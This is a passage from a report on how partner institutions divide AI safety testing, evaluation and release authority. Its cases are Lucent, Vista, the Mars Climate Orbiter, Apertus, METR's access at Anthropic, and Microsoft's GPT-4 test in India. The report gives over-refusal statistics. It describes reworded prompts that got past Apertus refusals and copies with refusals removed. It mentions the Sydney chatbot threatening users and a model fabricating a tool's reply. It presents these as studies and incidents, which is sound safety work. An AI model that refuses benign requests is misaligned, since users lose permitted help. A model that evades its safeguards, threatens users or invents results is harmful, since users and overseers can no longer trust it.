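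A sample of publications also leaves out every team that never published. Cummings points out that a team can fail before then by never submitting a proposal, winning no grant, splitting the money and working separately, or writing nothing. A team's size can also change, so a paper may list five authors when nine people took part at some point. Readers may also assume that a paper with many authors is better. For these reasons, and because smaller studies that asked about working life mostly found larger teams to be less well coordinated, he treats the link between size and output as a puzzle.

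His practical advice depends on how closely the parts of the work must fit together. He expects one team of 15 to publish more than three teams of five when members can work fairly independently, but expects the three small teams to do better when members have to combine their parts continually. Safety work includes both kinds of task. Twenty institutions can each test a model in a different language with little contact, but someone has to bring all the results together to decide whether a combination of weak ones makes the model unsafe to release.

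### Splitting software across sites

Software research shows in more detail what goes wrong, because engineers eventually have to make their separate pieces run together. At Lucent, Herbsleb and Grinter interviewed ten managers and technical leads, then held eight more interviews about integration, when the sites assembled the product. They also read project documents and the company's review of the first release. The British site was new, while the German engineers had years of experience with similar systems.

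The managers had assigned each component of the product to one site. Written specifications described how the components would exchange messages but left out details such as message types and expected speed. Each group also wrote simulators, small programs that stood in for the other groups' components during testing. A simulator behaved as its makers assumed the real component would, so the tests passed even when the assumptions were wrong. The engineers discovered the conflicts only when they tried to connect the real components.

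Engineers who noticed a gap in the specification often settled it between themselves without recording what they had agreed. In one case, two developers decided that one component would check all the data it sent so that the other wouldn't have to. The testers didn't know this, fed the second component bad data and filed a series of bug reports. The company regarded this as wasted time. For a safety tester, though, bad data would be reasonable to try, since the first component's checks might fail.

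Control over software changes was also uneven at first, because nearly all the members of the board that decided on them came from one site. They didn't understand the new code at the other site, so they approved changes that broke it and didn't realize it for a long time. The company largely solved the problem by adding an architect from the other site to the board. A joint release board could have the same weakness if none of its members understood what a partner had built.

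Engineers at different sites also missed the chance conversations that happen in corridors and at coffee machines. One engineer described a conversation of this kind in which he and a co-worker discovered that they had made contradictory assumptions about where a chip would go, and resolved the matter in minutes. Neither had any reason to call a meeting, because neither knew they disagreed. Between sites, engineers often couldn't find out who was responsible for a component, and some looked for names at the bottom of web pages. When reaching someone took days, they sometimes stopped checking their assumptions and took the risk.

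One fault lasted for weeks because a developer couldn't see a tester's screen. The instructions told users to leave a field blank to see all faults, but the tester was typing the word "blank". The developer travelled to the other site and spotted the mistake immediately.

These interviews explain how coordination can fail, but they come from one product at one company. Kraut and Streeter (1991), in *Coordination in Large Scale Software Development*, had earlier surveyed staff on 65 projects at a large software developer and received 563 usable replies. Staff felt less well informed and less well coordinated when their work was technically uncertain or depended heavily on other groups. More personal contacts outside the project helped information flow, especially on uncertain work. Respondents also thought design reviews and customer tests, which let people with different jobs question one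 another's work, were underused relative to their value.

In *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (2003), James Herbsleb and Audris Mockus measured how much longer work takes when it is split between sites. They combined surveys with records of individual code changes. A change that involved more than one site took about two and a half times as long as a similar change at a single site. Multi-site changes also tended to involve more people, and the number of people was strongly related to how long a change took. They confirmed the main findings in another organisation with a different product.

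Delay can become a safety problem when the release date is fixed. If a test that would take 10 days at one site takes 25 days across several, and the partners have allowed two weeks, they have to postpone the release or drop part of the test. Herbsleb and Mockus didn't study this choice, and a project with a flexible date might only be delayed.

### Why Windows Vista came out differently

Two studies of Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system looked at quality instead of speed. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nachiappan Nagappan, Brendan Murphy and Victor Basili asked whether a company's structure could predict which parts of a program would fail after release. For each component, they recorded how many engineers had worked on it, how many of those had left, and how far up the management hierarchy one had to go to find a manager whose staff had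 made most of the changes. About 86% of the components their model identified as failure-prone actually were, and it identified about 84% of all the failure-prone components. Models based on features of the code, such as its complexity or how often it changed, predicted failures less accurately.

In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (2009), Christian Bird and colleagues sorted Windows Vista's components by how widely the engineers who wrote them were spread, from a single building to several continents. Components written by distributed teams failed only negligibly more often after release than those written by teams in one place. The gap shrank further when the researchers allowed for the number of developers. They also checked whether Microsoft had given distributed teams the easier components, and found little difference in complexity or in how thoroughly the teams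 had tested them.

These results differ from Lucent's partly because they concern different outcomes. A team may take longer to fix its misunderstandings and still finish with sound software. The companies' circumstances also differed. Lucent had paired an established site with a new one, and each site kept its own records of code changes. Bird and colleagues suggest that Microsoft avoided many of the usual problems because its sites shared tools, schedules and managers, and communicated often.

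| Study | What separated the people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Kiesler, 491 collaborations | University, usually with distance | Knowledge, tools and training |
| Cummings and colleagues, semiconductor firm | Distance and working hours | Delay between pairs of colleagues |
| Herbsleb and Mockus | Site | Time to complete a change |
| Nagappan and colleagues | Management structure | Failures after release |
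| Bird and colleagues | Distance | Failures after release |

Together, the Vista studies suggest that how a company divides ownership of a component can affect quality more than how far apart its engineers work. They don't prove this, because engineers from many parts of a company may be brought in to work on a component that already has problems. All of Vista's engineers also worked for Microsoft, so they had the common management that separate institutions lack. The small effect of distance on Vista's quality is therefore reassuring for a firm with several offices, but it is much weaker evidence about a consortium.

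### Remote work since the pandemic

Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu found in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2023) that distant teams remained at a disadvantage even as video calls and shared documents greatly improved. They analysed 20 million research papers and four million patents from the past half-century. A paper counted as disruptive if later work tended to cite it without also citing the older work it built on. Teams spread over several cities were consistently less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place. Members of the dispersed teams worked together more on late, technical tasks and less on conceiving ideas and designing the research.

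Disruption measures novelty, and a safety test can be valuable without being novel. The finding about tasks may be more relevant. A distant partner can easily run a test that somebody else designed, but deciding what could go wrong is closer to the early, conceptual work that distant teammates shared less. However, the measure can't show whether distant testers overlook hazards.

For *The Effects of Remote Work on Collaboration among Information Workers* (2022), Longqi Yang and colleagues studied communication records from 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States. After the whole company went remote during the pandemic, the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people outside their usual groups fell by about a quarter. Employees also relied more on messages and less on live conversation. The researchers used data on staff who had already worked remotely to help separate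 the effect of remote work from other effects of the pandemic.

Distance can also reduce how much colleagues check each other's work. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large firm whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Engineers in the same building as all their teammates received roughly a fifth more written comments on their code than engineers with a teammate elsewhere. This difference largely disappeared when everyone worked from home. Sitting together also reduced the amount of code engineers wrote, especially senior engineers.

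Remote work doesn't always do harm. In *Hybrid Working from Home Improves Retention without Damaging Performance* (2024), Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang report a randomised trial with 1,612 employees of the travel company Trip.com. Employees who could work from home two days a week were a third less likely to quit, and their performance reviews over the next two years were no worse. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the surveys, but these employees still spent three days a week in the office with colleagues from the same firm.

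Members' other commitments may matter as much as their location. In *So Many Teams, So Little Time* (2012), Cummings and Martine Haas studied 285 teams at a global company, using executives' ratings to measure performance. Teams did better when their members spent a larger share of their working time on them, and the benefit was greatest for widely spread teams. A tester whom a partner lends to an AI project for a few hours a week may therefore struggle most if the rest of the team is far away.

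AI tools are also changing how teams divide work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without an AI system. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. This difference largely disappeared among participants who used AI.

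A partner with an AI system may therefore need less help from specialists elsewhere. This would reduce the work of coordination, but it could also remove conversations in which the specialists would have noticed a false assumption. The experiment measured the quality of product ideas, so it doesn't show which effect is larger in safety work. It also took place in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks with little supervision.

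### How far the findings apply to AI safety

Even for ordinary science teams, the evidence is thinner than the amount of advice suggests. The National Academies found few studies of science teams in particular, and much of the guidance comes from research on other kinds of team. They describe most of the support for recommended practices as anecdotal or correlational. Practical difficulties are part of the reason. The National Academies note that whole teams are hard to recruit, that studies need to follow them for years, and that some scientists distrust surveys and interviews.

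Large science projects, as the National Academies committee describes them, resemble a consortium building an AI model. They often consist of several teams that share a goal but also have their own aims, which may conflict. The committee warns that people join and leave as the work moves between phases, which can make it unclear who is responsible for what. It considers several practices promising, including a written team charter and regular meetings to review what went well and badly. The US National Science Foundation already expects applicants for many of its large research centres to set out roles clearly and explain how the parts of the work depend on one another.

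The outcomes measured in these studies, mostly publications, citations, people's own reports, delays and bugs, are a poor guide to safety. If the medicines partners had skipped the test of the finished app, they would have held fewer meetings, finished sooner and perhaps published earlier, so their project would have looked better on most of these measures. Neither these studies nor a survey of BigScience's volunteers counted the hazards that a team missed.

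The Vista studies measured failures after release, which come closest to the harms that safety work misses because they are faults that got past the testers. But a crash is easy to notice and report, while a patient who receives bad advice about a medicine may never learn that it was bad, or may blame the resulting illness on something else. Two teams could therefore have similar numbers of reported failures even if one had missed far more of these hidden harms.

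The mechanisms probably carry over to AI development better than the numbers do, because they don't depend on the product being telephone software. Nothing suggests that an AI safety test across two institutions would take two and a half times as long. But a university that tests a model before another partner compresses it is in much the same position as an engineer at Lucent who tested against a simulator. Both have tested a stand-in and need someone to tell them when the real thing changes. The Lucent change board shows how people can hold authority over work that they don't understand.

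Giving each location a semi-independent task is a common way to reduce the need for communication in distributed projects, and the National Research Council advises project leaders to consider it. This works well for a component that engineers can specify and test separately, but it could be risky for safety. The warning in the medicines app disappeared only when the parts were combined, and Widder and Nafus's interviews suggest that engineers tend to leave such harms to other teams. Partners who divide the work this way still need someone to test the whole system.

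More coordination isn't always better for safety. A tester who talks to the developers every day learns how the model works, but may also come to share their assumptions or find it awkward to report a serious fault. Studies that measure success by how smoothly teams work together can't show when keeping testers and developers somewhat separate would be useful.

Researchers could measure missed hazards by planting known faults in copies of a model and assigning the copies at random to teams from one institution or several. They would then count the faults that each team found and reported to someone able to act. Funders could also randomise requirements across real projects. Cummings proposed something similar for research grants, with some review panels assessing how applicants planned to combine their work and others not. A trial with planted faults would still leave out the commercial pressure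 of a real release, and an institution that knew it was taking part might test more carefully than usual.

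## Who is answerable for safety testing

Finding every planted fault is only part of what people call safety testing. Someone must also give the testers the model, someone must decide how much the faults matter, and someone must answer for hazards the testers weren't asked to look for. A single firm may leave all of this to one department, but partner institutions tend to divide it. A table that assigns "testing" to a university doesn't show which of these tasks the university has taken on.

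In the medicines project, the row "test the finished app" covers four responsibilities. The university's researchers can run the test by putting questions to the app and recording its answers. The companies have to supply access and evidence, because only the deploying company can hand over a working copy of the app with its real settings, and only the training company can disclose that it compressed the model. Judging the result requires a pharmacist who knows which missing warnings are dangerous, and a threshold that the partners agreed on before they saw the answers. If a patient is later harmed, someone also has to explain why 300 questions in German seemed enough.

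That last duty is accountability in the strict sense, and it is hard to assign to a tester. If the university tests the uncompressed model competently and reports the results honestly, it has done what it agreed to do, but the app is still untested. Whoever set the scope and controlled the access has to answer for that gap. In a RACI table, the university could therefore be listed as responsible (R) for this row, but the accountable (A) partner should be one that can widen the test, obtain the material and pay for both.

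### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the company Lockheed Martin Astronautics shared the work on the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite that NASA launched in December 1998. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), Lockheed Martin designed the spacecraft and led the integration and testing of its flight systems. JPL managed the overall project, designed the navigation and was responsible for mission assurance. After the launch, Lockheed Martin operated the spacecraft and JPL navigated it.

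Sunlight pressing on the orbiter's solar panel tended to turn the craft, and onboard flywheels absorbed the turning. Operators periodically fired small thrusters so that the wheels could slow down, and each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which JPL's navigators used to estimate the orbiter's path. The interface document, which specified the data that the two sides' software exchanged, required the file to be in newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators took every push to be less than a quarter of its real size.

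Each error was small, but the lopsided solar panel made the firings 10 to 14 times as frequent as the navigators had expected, and the errors built up over nine months. The navigators meant the orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars, and it needed to stay at least 80 kilometres up to survive. Later calculations indicated that it had come within 57 kilometres. NASA lost contact with it on 23 September 1999.

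Each half of this system could have passed its own test. A program that reports 10 pound-seconds for a push of 10 pound-seconds is correct, and a navigation model that treats "10" as 10 newton-seconds can still calculate the effect of a push that size correctly. The fault appears only when one program's output becomes the other's input. An end-to-end test would have fed data from a known thruster firing into the ground software and compared the navigators' predicted path with an independent calculation.

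A simpler check would also have worked here. Because the program broke a written specification, somebody could have compared the file with the interface document without simulating the flight. The investigators listed inadequate verification of ground software among the contributing causes, and they told the team flying a sister spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, to audit all data that passed between JPL and Lockheed Martin. But checks against a specification find only the faults that its writers thought to rule out. The engineers at Lucent also had specifications, and they lost time over matters the documents didn't settle.

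During the flight, from the spring of 1999, navigators noticed that calculations based on different tracking data disagreed, but they reported this only informally and nobody resolved it. In the last week, their estimate of the closest approach fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it fell to as little as 110. That was still above the lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive, and the team did not carry out a fifth course correction that might have raised its path. The investigators also found that the navigation team was understaffed and unfamiliar with the spacecraft.

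JPL was responsible for the project as a whole, since it held mission assurance, but the project lacked a working procedure for turning doubts that arose where two organisations' work met into a decision. Tom Gavin, the JPL administrator to whom the project managers reported, declined to blame Lockheed Martin and called the loss "an end-to-end process problem" in the news report *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*. His answer separates the party that made the error from the one that had to explain why nobody caught it. For the lander, the investigators recommended a single overall mission manager, independent reviews of critical events and a matrix for verifying every requirement.

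The partners in an AI project can copy only part of the matrix. They can specify and check the units in a file, the maximum length of an answer or the version of a model, but they cannot list every dangerous thing a patient might ask.

### How the Apertus team tested its second release

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, led the development of Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models released in October 2026. Contributors came from several other institutions. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety work in unusual detail. It starts from the fact that anyone who downloads an open model's weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The team therefore had to find out what the models could do once they no longer refused.

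The safety work had three stages. During training, the team taught the models to behave safely with ordinary users. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples in the first round of fine-tuning showed refusals, so most of the safety behaviour came from later rounds. The team used three safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to guide this work and held the others back, so that good scores on the held-back benchmarks would not simply reflect tuning to those tests. It also tracked how often the models refused requests that merely looked harmful. On a hard set of such requests, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5%, although some requests in the set deserved refusal.

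The team then ran benchmarks on the versions it was considering for release. The smaller model complied with 1.3% of plainly harmful requests but with 31.5% of harmful requests that people had reworded to get around its refusals. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main protection against misuse is the models' limited ability rather than their training.

In the final stage, staff reviewed every release candidate by hand. They posed as malicious users over several conversations and tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They also examined copies after removing the internal mechanism behind refusals. Three outside bodies had early access, including to these altered copies. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland examined whether the models would help with hacking, the Spiez Laboratory covered chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and the defence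 department's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk.

One severe and likely hazard is enough to block a candidate at this stage, but the team blocked none. The altered copies produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but the reviewers judged that none would be enough on its own for someone working at home or went beyond what is already on the web. The candidates warned users about harmful health advice in every language tested except Serbian, the low-resource one. The team decided not to block them because they still did better than other widely used open models. This comparison makes sense for a criminal, who could pick a worse model, but it is less reassuring for a Serbian speaker with a medical question, who is exposed to whichever model an app uses.

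Xu and colleagues call the manual review "blocking", but they don't name the person or body that can block. The safety and security lead makes a recommendation, which goes with the full review "to inform a release/no-release decision". Their chapter on release and governance covers the licence, the known limitations and outside testing, but doesn't identify who makes that decision. The list of contributors names three project leaders, two at EPFL and one at ETH Zurich, and puts staff from four institutions under evaluations and safety, with CSCS's people mostly under infrastructure. It doesn't show what would happen if the safety lead advised against release and the project leaders disagreed, or whether the institutions would vote. An internal agreement may well cover this, but the project has publicly documented who ran the tests much better than who had authority over the result.

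Outsiders also can't fully check the judgement, because the team keeps its detailed criteria private in case they help attackers. It offers the review itself on request. The team's published table is more useful for accountability, because it compares the tests with two standard lists of AI hazards and marks the gaps. For example, the team did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice, and ran out of time to add a planned benchmark on how people interact with the models. The table doesn't justify these gaps, but critics can use it to ask about specific omissions.

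A month before the release, the project also gave the models to 15 organisations to try out for deployment. The trials revealed faults of the same kind as the orbiter's. The Swiss firm Infomaniak contributed software for running the image and audio encoders on graphics chips. The Apertus team reviewed it and found that encoding several files as one padded batch changed the codes that reached the model. Another firm, OnPrem.ai, traced a failure in which the larger model asked another program for information and then made up the program's reply. The cause was a faulty configuration, which the team corrected. These were compatibility checks, but if a model made up a reply from a database of drug interactions, that would be a safety failure, and a review of the weights alone could miss it.

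Whoever builds a product on the models has to do the rest of the testing. *Apertus v1 Technical Report* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) advises users to deploy the first version only after adapting it extensively to their purpose and testing it further. People who download version 1.5 must accept an acceptable-use policy, and the project records their acceptance. This record shows who has taken on a duty, but not whether they have carried it out.

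### What outside evaluators answer for

The three bodies that tested Apertus supplied findings, and the project judged those findings. An outside evaluator can also judge an argument made by the developer. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) reviewed one section of a risk report that Anthropic had written about its Claude models. The section covered the danger of catastrophe if the models automated research and development, and METR assessed whether Anthropic's argument held up.

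METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence METR used. Some came from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report. METR also tries to mark the conclusions that depend on material readers can't see. METR can fairly answer for its reading of that evidence, but not for evidence that Anthropic never collected or for the sections METR did not review.

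In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR a much larger role. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company worries that design details could leak because evaluators may also work for competitors, but it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. Anthropic therefore still decides when to share these details.

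Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist that METR remove passages that fall into narrow categories. METR may object in public as long as it doesn't reveal what the removed passages contained. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a later risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

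Anthropic is also developing a middle tier, whose evaluators will receive more information than SecureBio does and can publish without approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised to bring in outside evaluators in a similar way. CNA reported that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets.

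| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus and three outside bodies | Release candidates, including copies without refusals | Project summarises the findings | No public terms |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval | Part of the approval |
| Anthropic and METR | Close to that of internal risk staff | No veto | Narrow categories; METR may object publicly |
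| Anthropic's planned middle tier | More information than SecureBio receives | No approval needed | Evaluators may object publicly |

These differences affect how much each evaluator can answer for. When the scope is fixed, the company that agreed to it has to explain what it left out. Wide access shifts some of that burden to the evaluator, because a resident team that could have looked at a hazard may have to explain why it didn't. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubted that six people could audit a company of Anthropic's size, since they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it points to a real risk that outsiders will assume METR has checked everything it was free to check.

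Just before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication of assessments, according to CNA. Delay matters most around a release. If an assessor finds a fault in May but publishes in July, customers who adopt the model in June won't know about the fault. The assessor can warn the company at once, but the reported terms don't give the assessor the power to stop the release.

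Evaluators are also accountable to few people. METR's team at Anthropic has signed binding agreements, so the company can hold it to account for a leak, but if the team misses a serious hazard, it mainly risks its reputation. The companies also choose their evaluators, which is a concern among experts, according to CNA. Anthropic's stated requirements include that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially, which removes some of the pressure to be lenient. METR's staff at Anthropic are kept separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects trade secrets, but it could also stop METR from using what it learns at Anthropic when it assesses other developers.

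### When one firm can leave safety to the next

A developer has less reason to test a system if it expects a customer to test it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes this incentive mathematically. In the paper's model, a developer makes a general-purpose AI system, and a downstream firm adapts it for a particular market. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from either firm or both.

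The order of moves matters. The regulator announces its rules, and the firms agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then builds in a level of safety, g. Finally the downstream firm raises it to s, the safety of the finished product. Either firm can pull out, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, revenue depends only on safety, and the payoffs are:

- Developer: δrs − c₀g²
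- Downstream firm: (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)²

Here δ is the developer's share, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. Because the costs are squared, each improvement costs more than the last.

In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1. If the developer and the downstream firm split the revenue equally, the downstream firm, which moves last, earns half the revenue from each extra unit of safety. It stops when the next improvement would cost more than it would earn, which happens after it has added 0.25. The developer can predict this, makes the same calculation and also adds 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.50.

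Now suppose the regulator requires 0.49 from the downstream firm alone, a level the product already exceeds. If the developer builds in anything between 0 and 0.24, the downstream firm has to make up the difference, and the product comes out at exactly 0.49. Spending within that range gains the developer nothing, so it may as well spend zero and collect half of 0.49, or 0.245, instead of the 0.1875 it would make by carrying on as before. The downstream firm does all the work for a tiny profit, which is still better than pulling out.

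| Rule | Developer builds in | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Downstream firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 downstream, equal split | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.49 downstream, new split | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.370 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 downstream | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

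In the third row, which shows the paper's own solution, the firms renegotiate the split after hearing the rule and choose the one that maximises their combined payoff. The developer's share rises to about 88%. Both firms then do slightly less than before, and the downstream firm makes no profit. Laufer and colleagues report that safety also declines under other standard models of the bargain.

A minimum safety rule can reduce safety by more than the drop from 0.50 to 0.49. With an equal split, the firms would reach 0.50 without a rule, and the same formulas show that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum. A minimum of 0.38 would therefore cut safety by nearly a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one moderately above 0.50 makes the product safer.

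Rules that bind both firms can leave everyone better off, as the last row shows. Without such rules, each firm pays the full cost of its own improvements but receives only half the revenue from them, so both do too little. Each would be willing to do more if the other had to do the same.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, given costs of this shape, for every fixed split in which both firms get a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires. They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the firms choose performance as well as safety, and again found backfiring when the minimum was just below the unregulated level. These results are not evidence about real companies, and Laufer writes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

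One doubtful assumption is that the two firms' safety work is interchangeable, since an app maker can't easily repair a weakness that came from the training data. Limiting what the downstream firm can do weakens the result but doesn't eliminate it. If that firm could add at most 0.30, the developer would have to build in 0.19 to reach the minimum of 0.49, which is still less than the 0.25 it would have built in with no rule. The outcome changes if the rule covers a hazard that only the developer can fix, because the developer then has to do that work or lose the sale.

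Another assumption of the model is that safer products earn more. Buyers can often see whether an app crashes, but not whether it gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers. If they pay nothing for safety they can't see, neither firm has a commercial reason to provide it. Even a weak minimum standard would then help, because there would be little voluntary effort for it to displace.

A developer with thousands of customers may also behave differently, because cutting its safety work in response to a rule on pharmacies could lose it business in sectors without such a rule. But in the paper's example of one developer and three downstream firms, a rule on the downstream firms made two of the three products less safe, which suggests that the risk of losing business is only a partial safeguard.

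Finally, real partners can make binding promises about safety, whereas the firms in the model can bargain only over money. The university and the deploying company in the medicines project could refuse to go ahead unless the training company agrees to a minimum set of tests. Judging by the model, the training company might welcome this if the others accepted similar duties. But they would need to check that it had done the tests properly, which requires access and evidence that large developers rarely give their customers.

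## Who can approve or block a release

With enough access and evidence, the university in the medicines project would find that the app cuts off its drug warnings. It could report this to its partners, but unless they have given it the power to stop a release, the deploying company could still launch the app the next morning. An agreement under which the university "reviews" each version doesn't settle whether it has that power, because "review" can mean several different powers.

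### Advice, consultation, veto and approval

| Power | What the university may do | If it objects | If it never replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Give an opinion | Release can go ahead | Release can go ahead |
| Consultation | Comment before the others decide | Release can go ahead once the others have considered the comments | Release can go ahead after the deadline for comments |
| Veto | Forbid the release | No release | Release can go ahead |
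| Final approval | Permit the release | No release | No release |

If the university holds a veto, it has to spot a problem and object in time, whereas if the release needs its approval, the companies have to give it whatever it needs to say yes. The difference matters only when the university doesn't answer promptly, for example because its only pharmacist is ill or the training company sends the model late. Approval protects better against missing evidence, but it lets a slow reviewer hold up a sound product for months. The partners could agree to treat ten days of silence as consent, but that would turn the approval into a veto.

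A company can divide these powers among several bodies. OpenAI published a plan in December 2023 under which an advisory group would review safety reports, executives would make the decisions and the board of directors could reverse them, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). The power to reverse a release is useful for a chatbot on the company's own servers, which the company can switch off, but would do little once people have downloaded a model's weights. OpenAI later made its Safety and Security Committee a board committee. It gave this committee and the full board oversight of model launches, including authority to delay a launch until safety concerns are resolved, according to its *Update on safety and security practices*.

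A safety body has authority over a release only if the deploying company can't release the model without its approval, whatever the body's charter calls it. The barrier can be technical. For example, the training company might keep the weights on its own servers and give the deploying company access only after a university approves the release. The barrier can also be a contract with a penalty large enough that nobody would break it. If the deploying company already has a working copy and would lose nothing by launching before the university approves, the university's veto works only if the company chooses to obey it.

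### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI ran into this problem with their joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, supplied its computing power and wanted to use its models in the Bing search engine. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that they had established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment". OpenAI wrote in its own summit statement that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". On paper, the board therefore held final approval over both companies' deployments, though not over training. GPT-4, the large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model to cross a threshold for deployment.

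By then Microsoft had been testing a Bing chatbot code-named Sydney in India for more than two years. A spokesperson said in February 2023 that the tests had begun in late 2020 with "earlier models", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*. During 2022, Microsoft added an early version of GPT-4 to the Indian tests before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. That November, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney was misbehaving. Microsoft opened the chatbot to a wider public in February 2023, and it was soon threatening some users. One Microsoft manager wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without complaints of this kind, then acknowledged that his team had missed some.

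The missing review became public in June 2024, in a *New York Times* story that the NZ Herald republished. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing in India contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard from others that Microsoft hadn't obtained the safety board's approval. By his account, the board found out through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

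Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, disputed this. He said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

In April 2026 the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the joint board's clearance. Their investigation of OpenAI drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If so, Shaw's denial was wrong about the model, and Kokotajlo's second-hand account was right.

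### What remains in dispute

Shaw's remark about a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. The companies may have renamed or reorganised the body, which would make it unclear which body Microsoft should have asked in 2022 or what rules that body followed.

People also disagree about whether the board was joint or OpenAI's own. Both companies called it joint in 2023, and so did Kokotajlo. But Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, treated it as OpenAI's own when she testified in 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. If the board was joint, Microsoft ignored a rule it had helped to write. If it was OpenAI's alone, Microsoft had a duty to wait only if it had promised to, and OpenAI had handed over a model without making sure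 its own review came first. The companies' 2023 statements are the better evidence, because both companies described the arrangement in formal documents while it was in operation.

It is also possible that some people at Microsoft didn't think the rule applied. It required a review before a release or deployment, and engineers often try a feature on a small share of users without calling it either. Those users could still get bad answers, and nobody had told them which model they were using. Partners can close this loophole if they define a release by who can use the model. The review would then come before any member of the public could use it, whatever the developers called the test.

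It is harder to establish what OpenAI knew. According to Madhyamam's summary of the *New Yorker* article, OpenAI advised against the test, but Microsoft did not disclose it to OpenAI's leadership at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if OpenAI objected to a proposal and never heard that Microsoft had gone ahead. Someone may also have confused the Indian test with the public launch of the Bing chatbot. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching the chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, and Microsoft launched it anyway, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft was free to do so because OpenAI's warning was only advice.

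OpenAI's directors, who oversaw both the safety staff and the executives, learned of the test by accident. According to a *New Yorker* passage quoted in *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a board meeting and asked whether she had heard about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, said the matter was "kind of completely ignored". The word "breach" suggests that at least some OpenAI staff regarded the review as compulsory.

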